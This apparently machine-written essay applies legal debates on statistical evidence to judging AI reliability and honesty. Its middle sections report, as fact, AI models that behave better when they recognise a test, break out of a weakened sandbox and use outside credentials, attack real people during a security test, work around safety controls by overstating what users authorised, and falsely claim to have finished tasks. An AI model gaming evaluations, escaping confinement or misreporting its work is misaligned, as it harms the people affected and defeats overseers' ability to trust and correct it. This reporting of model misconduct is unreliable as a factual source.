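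The philosopher Martin Smith argues in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that a court often can't tell whether its evidence is sensitive. Suppose the witness did see a blue bus but had a grudge against the company and would have blamed it whatever color the bus was. The testimony is insensitive, and it is also a problem for the causal account, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge can still properly rely on it.

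Statistics can also be sensitive without being good enough to convict. In Smith's example, looters stole 99 of the 100 televisions carried out of a shop, and the police stop Joe with one of them. If Joe stole it on impulse, the evidence is sensitive to his guilt, because without the theft he would have gone home with nothing and there would have been no case against him. But the evidence is insensitive if he is the one customer who paid, so the court would have to know whether Joe is guilty before it could tell whether the evidence is sensitive.

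The same problem arises in testing AI. If the test questions leaked into an assistant's training data, it might have passed even if it were unsound, and the score alone would not show this. Evaluators can build a fault into a copy of the system and run the test again to see whether the copy fails, whereas a court cannot rerun an accident with a bus of a different colour. A planted fault may be easier to detect than a natural one, so catching it does not prove that the test would catch natural faults. Still, sensitivity is a more usable standard for AI systems than for witnesses.

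Some philosophers replace sensitivity with safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Michael Pardo argues that safety is what matters in law, but Enoch and Spectre (2019) doubt this in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. Ross notes that both conditions face a problem when a court reaches a false verdict on convincing evidence, because a false belief is never sensitive and, on the usual definition, never safe.

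The most serious objection comes from Enoch and colleagues themselves. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think anyone who chose the first would be making a fetish of knowledge. The same reasoning applies to buying software. If 99 percent of the assistants in one category are sound, and an assistant from another category has a 90 percent chance of being sound after a test, a firm with no other information should choose from the first category. The test's sensitivity is a reason to expect that more testing will help, but it does not make the tested assistant more likely to be sound than one from the first category.

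### Incentives

Enoch and colleagues conclude that the law should distrust bare statistics for a practical reason. They adapt an argument by the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico about character evidence, such as a defendant's earlier crimes. Character evidence may help courts to find the truth, but someone deciding whether to commit a crime today can't change a past record, so relying on it weakens the reason to obey the law. For statistics, the argument is:

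1. The law should give people a reason to behave well, so their chance of punishment should depend strongly on what they do.
2. What one person does hardly changes a statistic about a large group.
3. If courts punish people on the strength of such a statistic, each person's chance of punishment hardly depends on that person's conduct.
4. Relying on bare statistics therefore weakens the incentive to obey the law, while specific evidence of equal strength does not.

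If 98 percent of the people in a stadium are gatecrashers, a spectator who knows that the courts will convict on that figure alone has no legal incentive to buy a ticket.

Enoch and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this argument. A spectator can buy a ticket and keep it as proof. Ross adds that a bus company could track its fleet by GPS, and that the argument does not apply to a DNA match from a database search, because a person planning a crime does not expect to be convicted whether or not they commit it. Where there are no bad incentives, or other considerations outweigh them, Enoch and colleagues see no practical reason to reject a statistic, even if it is insensitive.

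The argument also works less well for the bus companies than for the spectators. Enoch and Fisher say that accepting market shares as proof would weaken both companies' incentives. But they compare the chances of being found liable after an accident, and careful driving also prevents accidents. Suppose that Blue Bus must pay $100,000 whenever a negligent driver causes an accident and nobody can identify the bus. If Blue Bus prevents one of its own accidents, it saves the full $100,000, as it would if courts always knew whose bus it was. With a witness who names the right company 70 percent of the time and otherwise names its rival, Blue Bus would save only $70,000 on average. The smaller company would never pay under the market-share rule, so only it would lose its legal incentive to take care.

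When customers judge all AI developers by the industry's record, each developer has little incentive to make its own system more reliable. Suppose that 20 companies sell equal numbers of legal assistants, and all of the assistants get 10 percent of answers wrong. If one company cuts its rate to 2 percent, the industry's rate falls only to 9.6 percent, so the company gets credit for 0.4 of the 8 percentage points it paid for. A company that lets its rate rise from 10 to 50 percent is judged almost as favorably, since the industry's rate rises only to 12 percent. Tests of each company's own assistant would give the first company full credit and reveal the second's decline.

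Ross's reply about tickets and GPS applies here too. A developer with a better product can publish its own test results, and it has a reason to do so if buyers use the industry's rate only until a developer supplies better evidence. The incentive argument is therefore strong against treating that rate as conclusive about a developer, but much weaker against using it as a starting point.

### Whether an error would need explaining

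Smith's own account begins with whether misleading evidence would need a special explanation. If ticket 72 wins a 100-ticket lottery, nobody looks for one, because some ticket had to win. If a witness reports a blue bus and the bus was not blue, there must be an explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination, or another company's bus with the Blue Bus logo.

Smith says that evidence gives a claim normic support if, given the evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. He proposes that a court should find against a defendant only if the evidence gives normic support to guilt or liability. A market share of 90 percent gives none, because it would take no special explanation for the bus to be one of the other 10 percent, so on his proposal a court should not find the company liable on that evidence. Unlike sensitivity, normic support depends only on the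 evidence before the court, and a judge can assess it without first deciding whether the defendant is guilty.

DNA evidence is a difficult case for this account. Sometimes the only evidence against a suspect is that their profile, already in a database, matches a sample from the crime scene. Even if the chance of a coincidental match is one in ten million, a coincidence would need no special explanation, so Smith's standard would block a conviction. He accepts this, but thinks it could be a reason to doubt either the standard or such convictions. He also concedes that he hasn't shown why the law should care about normic support. Enoch and Fisher challenge him on this point, arguing that a mistake that needs no explanation does as much harm as one that does.

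The normic support account favours checking an output over every kind of error rate, even one from testing the system itself. Suppose the second firm's test consisted of 20 questions and the assistant got them all right. An unsound assistant could do that by luck, which needs no special explanation. So a small test would give no normic support to the assistant's soundness, although it is specific evidence. But if a lawyer finds a decision in an official court database and the decision turns out not to exist, that does need a special explanation.

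Smith notes that evidence can give normic support to a claim without making it very probable, if the evidence could go wrong in many ways and one of them may well have occurred. The Post Office's Horizon software seems to fit this description. A false shortfall always had an explanation, such as a bug, so a shortfall on the screen gave normic support to the claim that money was missing. Yet the experts found strong evidence of a dozen or more bugs that caused lasting discrepancies. Smith thinks such cases favour requiring high probability as well as normic support.

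The idea is still useful for deciding what to do after an error. A firm that relied on the 90 percent figure and had an unsound assistant learns only that it was unlucky. If the assistant had instead passed a thorough test, the firm has a reason to ask what the test missed, and the answer may improve the next test.

### Respect for individuals

Some writers object that relying on bare statistics disrespects the defendant. Ross quotes David Wasserman's view that doing so "ignores the defendant's capacity to diverge from his associates or from his past". The argument assumes that people are free to act differently from others like them, and that a court must treat them accordingly. On this view, a verdict based only on what others did does not treat the defendant this way, so it wrongs him even if it is correct.

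Enoch and Fisher reply that the argument can't easily explain the bus example, where the defendant is a company, and that it confuses evidence about what people did with a theory of why they did it. Someone can conclude from a figure of 98 percent that a spectator probably gatecrashed without implying that the spectator was bound to.

Adams (2023), in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, argues that the state owes defendants a settled concern not to harm them wrongly. This concern would protect them in a range of circumstances, just as a true friend, unlike a fair-weather one, would help you even when it was inconvenient. A state that convicts on a bare statistic does not control its mistakes in this way, even if the verdict is correct. The account explains why people who think a defendant is probably guilty may still refuse to convict. But Adams regards bare DNA evidence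 as a boundary of the problem, because courts increasingly accept it and rejecting it would be a serious drawback for a theory. Enoch and Fisher, responding to an earlier argument of this kind, point out that every trial with fallible evidence exposes the defendant to a risk of injustice.

A legal assistant doesn't obviously have any of these claims to respect. It is a product, and copies of one version do not choose to differ. In a defence of statistical evidence, Ross discusses 100 prisoners in a yard, of whom 99 attacked a guard and one did nothing. Convicting all 100 would mean knowingly punishing an innocent person. A firm that refuses to buy any of 100 assistants because 99 are unsound also knowingly rejects a sound one, but it loses only a good tool. The tool's maker has a grievance, but it is about incentives and fair competition.

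Relying on statistics could be unfair to the people an AI system judges. In *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, Ross (2021) imagines that women commit 99.9 percent of game console thefts, and that a console disappears when only one man and one woman could have taken it. He thinks that figure should not be enough to convict the woman, because courts that repeatedly used such statistics would oppress a group. Innocent women would bear nearly all the risk of false conviction.

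Software can make the same inference without anyone stating the statistic. A program that scores people by comparing their records with those of past offenders turns a rate for similar people into a score for one person. This may be partly why such scores are disturbing, and a low average error rate doesn't resolve that concern. The neural network in the English hearing-loss litigation was a milder case. It used each man's own hearing test, but according to the Ministry's expert, it had actually learned how much a man resembled people who sue. One therefore needs to ask what an output is derived from before treating it as specific evidence about a person.

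### When a bare statistic is good enough

A minority of philosophers think that only prejudice makes a statistic seem worse than specific evidence of equal strength. Adams lists Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan among them, and Ross cites their 2019 paper as a defence of legal probabilism, the view that standards of proof are thresholds of probability. Koehler and Shaviro's point that courts are less accurate when they ignore base rates supports this view. Ross observes that a legal probabilist can still exclude bare statistics by adding a separate rule about what counts as sufficient evidence.

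Ross argues that verdicts on bare statistics are sometimes acceptable. He objects to theories that apply a rule for individual belief to courts, because individuals and courts face different choices. An individual can conclude that someone is probably guilty and act cautiously, but a court has to treat the defendant as guilty or not. He suggests that statistics make people uneasy because they make the possibility of error obvious, and that every legal system has to manage that possibility case by case. This could justify convicting on a DNA match but not convicting the prisoners.

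Most people who judge AI systems can act cautiously without reaching a final verdict. Enoch and colleagues accept that a deli's bad record is a good reason to avoid its sandwiches, even if one doesn't know that today's sandwich is bad. Similarly, a law firm can refuse a tool because similar tools have done badly, without concluding that this one is unsound, or it can buy the tool for a month and have a paralegal check every citation. The philosophical objections to statistical evidence therefore matter least when the decision is reversible and concerns a product, and most when it is final and falls on a person.

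Even in court, refusing statistics can be more unjust than relying on them. Ross describes workers who developed asbestos-related diseases after several employers had exposed them to the dust, so nobody could show which exposure was to blame. British courts accepted evidence about the increase in risk as enough. When victims of a carcinogenic drug could not identify which company had made their pills, some American courts divided liability among the manufacturers by market share.

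Mixed AI output could create the same difficulty. Suppose a clinic compiles a leaflet from the answers of three chatbots, a wrong dosage in it harms a patient, and nobody can tell which chatbot supplied that line. Each supplied a third of the text, and tests show that two of them get 1 percent of dosages wrong and the third gets 4 percent wrong. The probability that the third was the source is then 67 percent. These error rates would be the same whichever chatbot made this error, and a court that followed *Smith v. Rapid Transit* might refuse to rely on them. But dividing the damages in proportion to the rates would give the patient a remedy. It would also preserve the makers' incentives to reduce errors better than dividing the damages by market share, because the third maker could cut its share of the damages from two thirds to one third by reducing its error rate to 1 percent.

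## Can rates of error or deception show whether a particular AI system is telling the truth?

An error rate doesn't help determine whether an AI system's answer is truthful, because it includes both honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods without separating them. An answer key is enough to check whether the answer is correct, but checking whether it is truthful requires knowing what the system's own information supports, which is much harder to find out.

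Rates of deception measure the relevant behavior, but a system that recognizes an honesty test can pass by being honest only during the test. In that case, the test cases don't represent its ordinary use. Tests of knowledge mostly lack this weakness, because a system that recognizes an arithmetic test, for example, still has to do the arithmetic.

### What honesty tests measure

Some evaluators work without an answer key by comparing a model's statements with each other. The MASK benchmark (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) records a model's stated belief, then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure from a user or an operator's standing instructions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview stayed honest under this pressure 95.4 percent of the time.

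Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports a lower rate for Mythos 5.1 than for other recent Claude models. When its instructions called for it, the model wrote that aliens had built the pyramids. Its reasoning identified the claim as false but described the request as "low-harm". Some of these cases are closer to writing fiction on request than to lying, although a user who couldn't see the instructions might believe what the model wrote.

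The test used 904 prompts, so a measured rate of 95 percent would have a margin of error of only about 1.4 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that MASK detects inconsistency, so a model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would pass.

The same model can also be honest in one respect and less so in another. Anthropic ran about 4,100 automated audits of each model, using other AI models to set up situations and probe its behaviour. Compared with earlier models, Mythos 5.1 less often claimed falsely to have finished a task or misrepresented files and other inputs. A company that wants a coding agent should care more about these results than about the pyramids. An average of all the results would be a poor guide to either kind of honesty.

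Guessing is harder to classify. AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of factual questions that models answer without a search tool. Its score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with no credit for abstaining. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, about the same as Mythos 5, but it abstained less often and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A model could score 0.57 by answering 57 percent of the questions correctly and declining the rest, or by answering every question and getting 21.5 percent wrong. The score therefore can't distinguish a model that abstains when unsure from one that guesses.

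### When a system recognizes the test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Considering that it might be in a test is weaker than believing it, and neither has to change what a model does. Anthropic has a measure closer to behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus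 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's choices changed, or even whether they became better or worse.

Other system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, tell a similar story:

- Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than earlier models to leave flaws in its code unreported. There were hints that it recognized tests, with modest effects on its behaviour.
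- The internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, as Anthropic reported in June, again with modest effects so far.
- Claude Mythos 5 did not always mention its awareness of a test in its written reasoning, according to Anthropic, so counting the mentions would give too low a figure.
- OpenAI found cases in which GPT-6 Astra reasoned about how it was being evaluated and acted in ways that could undermine the assessment. Yet in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it produced about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports.

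One small experiment estimated how recognizing a test affects behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a sentence that described the environment as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent, so an estimate for one version can't be assumed to hold for the next. peralice calls the work very tentative. It used one environment, and peralice chose the sentence because it had been the most revealing in earlier experiments, which probably makes the effect look larger than it usually is.

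Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. The decline could mean that training had improved the models or that they had become better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an earlier disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over these two explanations for the better behaviour of newer models in a different set of tests.

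Suppose Mythos 5.2 never escaped when it recognized a test. If it recognized 43 percent of the scenarios, Anthropic's figure, its escape rate in the others would be 3.1/0.57, or 5.4 percent, which is still far below 39 percent. Recognition alone could explain the whole fall from 39 to 3.1 percent only if it suppressed 92 percent of the escapes. That would be possible at AISI's recognition rate of 96 percent, but not at Anthropic's. However, neither figure comes from the sandbox test, and AISI's includes cases in which the model only raised the possibility that it was being tested. Training therefore probably explains much of the improvement, but nobody has measured how much.

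### What a good result is still worth

How much test recognition weakens a clean record as evidence of honesty depends on how the system behaves when it recognizes a test. Suppose a system passes 20 honesty tests, and before testing it was equally likely to be one that never deceives users or one that deceives them in 20 percent of tempting situations. The last two rows of the table assume that the deceptive kind recognizes 96 percent of tests.

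| How a deceptive system behaves in tests | Chance that it passes all 20 | Likelihood ratio for honesty | Probability that the system is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recognizes no tests | 1.2% | 87 | 99% |
| It deceives half as often when it recognizes a test | 11% | 9 | 90% |
| It never deceives when it recognizes a test | 85% | 1.2 | 54% |

In the bottom row, 20 perfect results barely change the probability. More tests would help, since the system fails to recognize 4 percent of them, but it would take about 560 to provide as much evidence as 20 do in the top row. Developers can easily run that many, but the unrecognized tests may all be of one kind, perhaps the dullest ones. In that case, a thousand more would show only how the system behaves in dull situations.

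A system's suspicion that it is being tested makes its test results less representative if that suspicion is more common in tests than in real use. A system that also suspected a test in 96 percent of its real conversations would behave in much the same way in both, so its test results would still be representative. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's view that frequent suspicion makes the behaviour of the 5.2 models in real settings harder to predict. This is a weaker claim than saying that their good results are worthless.

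When a system may believe that a test situation isn't real, bad results keep more of their value as evidence than good ones. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Believing that a situation isn't real can make a model behave worse as well as better, so a developer might be tempted to dismiss a bad result. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such results as important evidence anyway, with good reason, because a system that wrongly concludes that it is in a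 simulation will sometimes do so when the people are real.

Outside testers also catch things that a developer's tests miss. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators caught several recent incidents that its own evaluations did not. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after the incidents. A handful of events therefore changed its judgement, although thousands of audits had looked reassuring.

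### Deception found in other models

Suppose researchers have caught several companies' models deceiving users. Whether this counts against a model that nobody has caught depends on what the models have in common.

Shared training methods are the best reason to think that one model's rate of deception is evidence about another's. If developers reward models for finishing tasks, a model that convincingly pretends to have finished will sometimes earn the reward, whoever trained it. Anthropic found a related fault in its own training, where some computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials, and the habit spread to exercises that didn't reward it. Faults can also persist between versions. An outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, then found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Järviniemi and colleagues saw results similar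 to Mythos 5's in models from other companies.

The main reason not to judge one model by the rates of others is that models differ widely. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely to produce output that misrepresented its reasoning, while Opus 4.7, from the same company, did not appear to do so. In Anthropic's sandbox test, the rates for five Claude models ran from 3.1 to 39 percent, with a mean of 14.3 percent and a standard deviation of about 14 points. Gray Swan's cheating rates vary even more across companies. Under the beta-binomial model, the mean of the five sandbox rates should count only as much as about five tests of a new model.

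Those five tests matter more if the new model's own tests are unreliable. In the bottom row of the table, 20 tests hardly moved the probability of honesty, so the answer depended almost entirely on the starting estimate, and there is little to base that estimate on besides the record of other models. For example, an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, accepts Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview has no unknown dangerous tendencies, but "substantially on priors", because it finds that the evidence for the reliability of the tests is often weak. Deception by other models also makes it more plausible that a model has a clean record because it recognized the tests. A buyer who knows that Fable 5.2 cheated less when told about a benchmark has some reason to ask whether a rival's model does the same.

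It can also be unclear which model a buyer should judge. When Fable 5.2's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. An honesty score for Fable 5.2 alone would not cover those answers. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with such substitutions behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 without them.

### Witnesses

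Courts have long dealt with statistics about truthfulness, and they mostly refuse to admit them as evidence about human witnesses. In *Snowden v. Singletary* (1998), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of Harold Snowden, whom a Florida jury had convicted of abusing children at the home where his wife looked after them. The evidence was almost entirely the accounts of three young children. Simon Miranda, an expert for the prosecution, testified that 99.5 percent of children tell the truth about abuse. The prosecutor told the jury that 995 of the 1,000 children Miranda had interviewed had been truthful, and repeatedly cited the percentage.

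The court ruled that this had made the trial fundamentally unfair, and ordered Florida to release Snowden or try him again. It said that only the jury may judge whether witnesses are credible. The error does not always undo a conviction. The court contrasted Snowden's case with an earlier one in which an expert had mentioned children's general credibility only once, briefly, and there was substantial other evidence of abuse.

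Miranda's figure would meet the low legal standard for relevance, but jurors who accepted it would have little left to decide. A 99.5 percent rate gives odds of 199 to 1 that a child is truthful. Even if the defence then produced evidence 20 times more likely if the child's story was false than if it was true, the odds would still be about 10 to 1 in favour of the story, a probability of 91 percent. The accuracy of the 99.5 percent figure was therefore crucial, but Miranda based it on his own experience of which children had told the truth. The opinion mentions no independent check, and the judges noted that the defence had no adequate way to counter the claim.

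A defender of such testimony could argue that jurors have mistaken ideas about how often children invent abuse, and that a sound rate would correct them. This argument is reasonable if researchers have measured the rate properly, but they had not done so for Miranda's.

Courts are more willing to hear evidence about a particular witness than about a class of people. Under Rule 608 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, someone who knows a witness may testify about the witness's reputation for truthfulness or give an opinion of it. Evidence that the witness is truthful is allowed only after the other side has attacked the witness's character. If the judge permits, a lawyer may cross-examine a witness about specific past lies, but generally may not bring in other evidence to prove them. Even evidence about the particular witness doesn't settle whether the testimony is true.

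Applied to AI, the same preference would favour tests of the disputed model over rates for chatbots in general. But a model can be tested in a way that no witness can. Anthropic made 904 attempts to get one model version to contradict its beliefs, and anyone with access to that version can repeat the test. The measured rate for that version is much better evidence than an acquaintance's opinion of a witness. Jurors also have a lifetime's experience of people who lie, and can watch a witness being cross-examined. They have much less basis for judging a chatbot, whose false statements can be as fluent as its true ones, so the case for leaving the question to their unaided judgement is weaker.

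Evidence of a witness's reputation has one advantage, though, because it comes from people who have dealt with the witness in ordinary life, when the witness had no reason to expect a test. The closest equivalent for AI is monitoring of real use. When Anthropic monitored its staff's work with Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it checked. The model sometimes did this by overstating what the user had authorized. This rate is reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught most cases, and AISI warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

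### *Walters v. OpenAI*

An American court has considered how general knowledge of a chatbot's errors affects a legal claim over one false statement. A journalist writing about a lawsuit asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint. ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of fraud and embezzlement, although the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes his suit as apparently the first over defamatory chatbot output.

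The summary could be shown to be false without an error rate. ChatGPT's general tendency to make mistakes was relevant to whether a reader would take the summary as fact. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have done so. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it could be inaccurate, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Walters had also not shown that the journalist believed the summary.

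A warning of this kind does not help readers distinguish true answers from false ones, because it accompanies both equally and so has a likelihood ratio of 1. It gives them reason to start with some doubt, and how much doubt is reasonable depends on the actual error rate. If chatbots came to summarize documents correctly 999 times out of 1,000, readers could reasonably believe the summaries despite the warning, and a developer could rely less on the warning as a defence.

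The judge also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters was a public figure, so he had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that he could not. Knowing that some of a system's outputs will be false is different from knowing that a particular output is false. Walters also argued that releasing a system that can make things up about people was careless in itself. The judge rejected this because it would make OpenAI liable for operating ChatGPT at all, whatever precautions it took.

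Under the ruling, error rates could still be evidence of carelessness if someone compares them with the rates that reasonable precautions would achieve. In the Thai legal tests, giving the leading models a search tool almost eliminated invented citations. A company that omitted such a tool from a legal product would be easier to criticize than one whose product made the same number of errors with every known safeguard.

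The conversation was far more useful than any rate for deciding whether ChatGPT had been truthful to the journalist. ChatGPT told him that it could not open the link to the complaint, but later summarized the complaint anyway. It had not read the complaint, so its summary went beyond what its information supported, and would have done so even if the summary had happened to be right.

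## Do statistics push out specific evidence?

In *Walters v. OpenAI* the conversation was available, but in many disputes the specific evidence is harder to obtain or weigh than a statistic. Critics of statistical evidence fear that statistics will displace specific evidence. People might let a precise number outweigh evidence that nobody can quantify, or investigators might accept a general figure and never obtain the logs. Experiments mostly suggest that people give statistics too little weight, but court records give more reason to worry about investigations.

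### Tribe's argument

Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, argued that mathematical evidence impresses jurors partly because they can't follow it, so they may give such arguments "a weight they cannot logically claim". One of his examples is the 1899 trial of Alfred Dreyfus, a French officer accused of writing a document that had reached the Germans. A prosecution witness found four coincidences among the first and last letters of repeated words in the document. He gave each a probability of 0.2 and multiplied these to get 0.0016. That is the probability of four coincidences in four attempts, but he had 26 letters in which to find them, and the chance of finding at least four was more than 70 percent. Lawyers on both sides said they had not understood a word of the demonstrations. A historian of the affair thought the judges who convicted Dreyfus had probably not understood them either,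 but that the scientific language had impressed them.

Tribe also worried about numbers that are correct. In *People v. Collins*, the California robbery case with the one-in-12-million figure, much of the other evidence was hard to quantify. The victim could not identify either defendant. The man said he had shaved off his beard about two weeks before the robbery, and there was testimony that the woman wore light clothes that day, although the witnesses had described dark ones. The court thought jurors could not put a number on the risk that the witnesses were wrong or the robbers were in disguise, and would be tempted to give the prosecutor's calculation too much weight. Even a figure smaller than one in 12 million would not have reduced that risk. In a passage that Koehler and Shaviro quote, Tribe predicted that hard data would "dwarf the soft variables", because people would assume that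 what they can't count doesn't exist.

A company choosing a coding agent could make the same mistake. It can easily put a benchmark score of 94 percent in a spreadsheet next to a rival's 91 percent, but the spreadsheet has no obvious place for an engineer's account of how the agent deleted a colleague's file and then hid the deletion.

### Experiments on verdicts

In experiments published in 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells tested how people respond to bare statistics. Participants judged a lawsuit by a woman who had watched a bus kill her dog but could not identify the bus. One group learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80 percent of the bus traffic on the road. Another group heard from an attendant whose records put a blue bus on the road at the time, and from a second witness who said that such records were wrong 20 percent of the time. On average, both groups thought there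 was about an 80 percent chance that a blue bus had killed the dog. But only 8.2 percent of those given the traffic figure found the company liable, compared with 67.1 percent of those given the attendant's records.

Wells then varied the evidence so that an expert had examined tyre tracks in both versions. In one, the expert said that the tracks matched 80 percent of the Blue Bus Company's buses and 20 percent of its rival's. In the other, the expert used a technique that is right 80 percent of the time and believed that a blue bus had hit the dog. Participants again gave the same probability in both versions but tended to find the company liable only in the second. So their reluctance to find it liable does not depend on whether anyone examined the scene. Wells thought that people ask whether the truth about the accident would make the evidence right or wrong. If a grey bus hit the dog,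 the expert's belief is false, but the percentages of matching buses are still correct. Wells's explanation resembles the philosophers' idea of sensitivity.

Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, tested a different explanation, that people hesitate when they can easily imagine the company's innocence. In one version, the expert believed that a blue bus was responsible but admitted under cross-examination that it could have been a grey one. Participants estimated the same probability as before but were less likely to find the company liable. If this explanation is right, specific evidence can lose its advantage over statistics without becoming weaker. A lawyer for an AI company might have the same effect by vividly describing how an employee could have typed the false quotation.

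These results are the opposite of what Tribe feared. People understood the statistic, but it influenced their verdicts less than equally strong testimony did. The common objection to statistics, that jurors will convict on a number alone, therefore has little support in the simplest cases. The experiments do not show that the verdicts were unreasonable, since several philosophers defend the same preference for testimony.

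### Experiments on probability

Participants in Wells's experiments estimated the probability correctly, but people often get it wrong when they have to combine a base rate with specific evidence. In Tversky and Kahneman's taxi problem, the correct probability that the taxi was blue is 41 percent, but most people focus on the witness's accuracy and neglect the small share of blue taxis.

Koehler and Shaviro answer Tribe with this research. They report that scientists and doctors make the same error, and that people use the base rate more when it concerns taxis in accidents instead of all taxis, though still less than Bayes' rule requires. One explanation for the error is that a particular witness is more vivid than a summary of many cases. Like the legal scholar James Brook before them, they also point out that Tribe seems to contradict himself by expecting jurors to overvalue statistics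 but the public to distrust verdicts that rely on them.

Tribe, however, was comparing numbers with evidence that has no number, such as a defendant's account of when he shaved. The taxi problem does not directly test his claim, because the witness's reliability is also a number. Wells's experiments do not directly test it either, because all the evidence in them came with the figure 80 percent.

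Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, came closer to that comparison. They gave 144 students a description of a shop robbery by a man in a ski mask. Police had caught a suspect nearby who matched the shop assistant's description in height, weight and clothing, and had found the mask and the money in a bin near him. The students estimated the probability of guilt from these facts, then estimated it again after reading that the suspect's hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the mask.

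Half of the students read that there was only a 2 percent chance of such a match if the suspect were innocent. The rest read that 2 percent of people have matching hair, which would be 20,000 people in a city of a million. The researchers looked for two opposite mistakes. Students who answered exactly 98 percent had apparently committed the prosecutor's fallacy by subtracting 2 from 100 and ignoring everything else. Students who did not change their estimate had committed the defence attorney's fallacy by giving the match no weight, apparently because thousands of other people would match too.

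| Answer | "2 percent chance if innocent" | "2 percent of people, or 20,000" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 98 percent (prosecutor's fallacy) | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| No change (defence attorney's fallacy) | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Neither | 50 | 57 | 107 |
| All students | 72 | 72 | 144 |

Overall the students gave the statistic less weight than Bayes' rule requires, which supports Koehler and Shaviro. But about 13 percent let the number replace the rest of the evidence, as Tribe predicted. An average can hide both mistakes, because people who overrate a statistic offset some of those who ignore it. If jurors resembled these students, a jury of twelve would have an 82 percent chance of including at least one person who made the prosecutor's mistake. The students worked alone from written summaries, though, and in a real jury the other jurors might correct that person.

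The harm depends on how strong the other evidence is. Someone who thought the suspect 20 percent likely to be guilty should raise this to 93 percent after the match, so answering 98 percent is not far wrong. Someone who started at 1 percent should raise it only to 34 percent. If only one student in 100 uses AI, a teacher whose program flags 2 percent of honest essays as AI-written could make the larger mistake and mostly accuse innocent students.

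### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

People often see a published accuracy figure for an AI system before they use it. In 2019 Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach published experiments in which people predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a machine-learning model. The researchers varied what they told participants about the model's accuracy and how accurate it proved to be. They measured how often participants changed a prediction to match the model's and how much participants said they trusted it.

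Both stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what they then observed, so the figure did not simply crowd out experience. Some shift of weight from the statistic to experience is correct. In the earlier example, the benchmark counts as much as 15 tests on the buyer's own tasks, so its weight falls to a third after the buyer has checked 30 answers.

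This result may not carry over to a lawyer using a research assistant. The participants could learn how accurate the model had been, but a lawyer learns this only by checking the citations. A lawyer who trusts a published figure and therefore checks nothing will never collect the observations that could correct it. The statistic then pushes out specific evidence, even if the lawyer would weigh the two sensibly if they had both.

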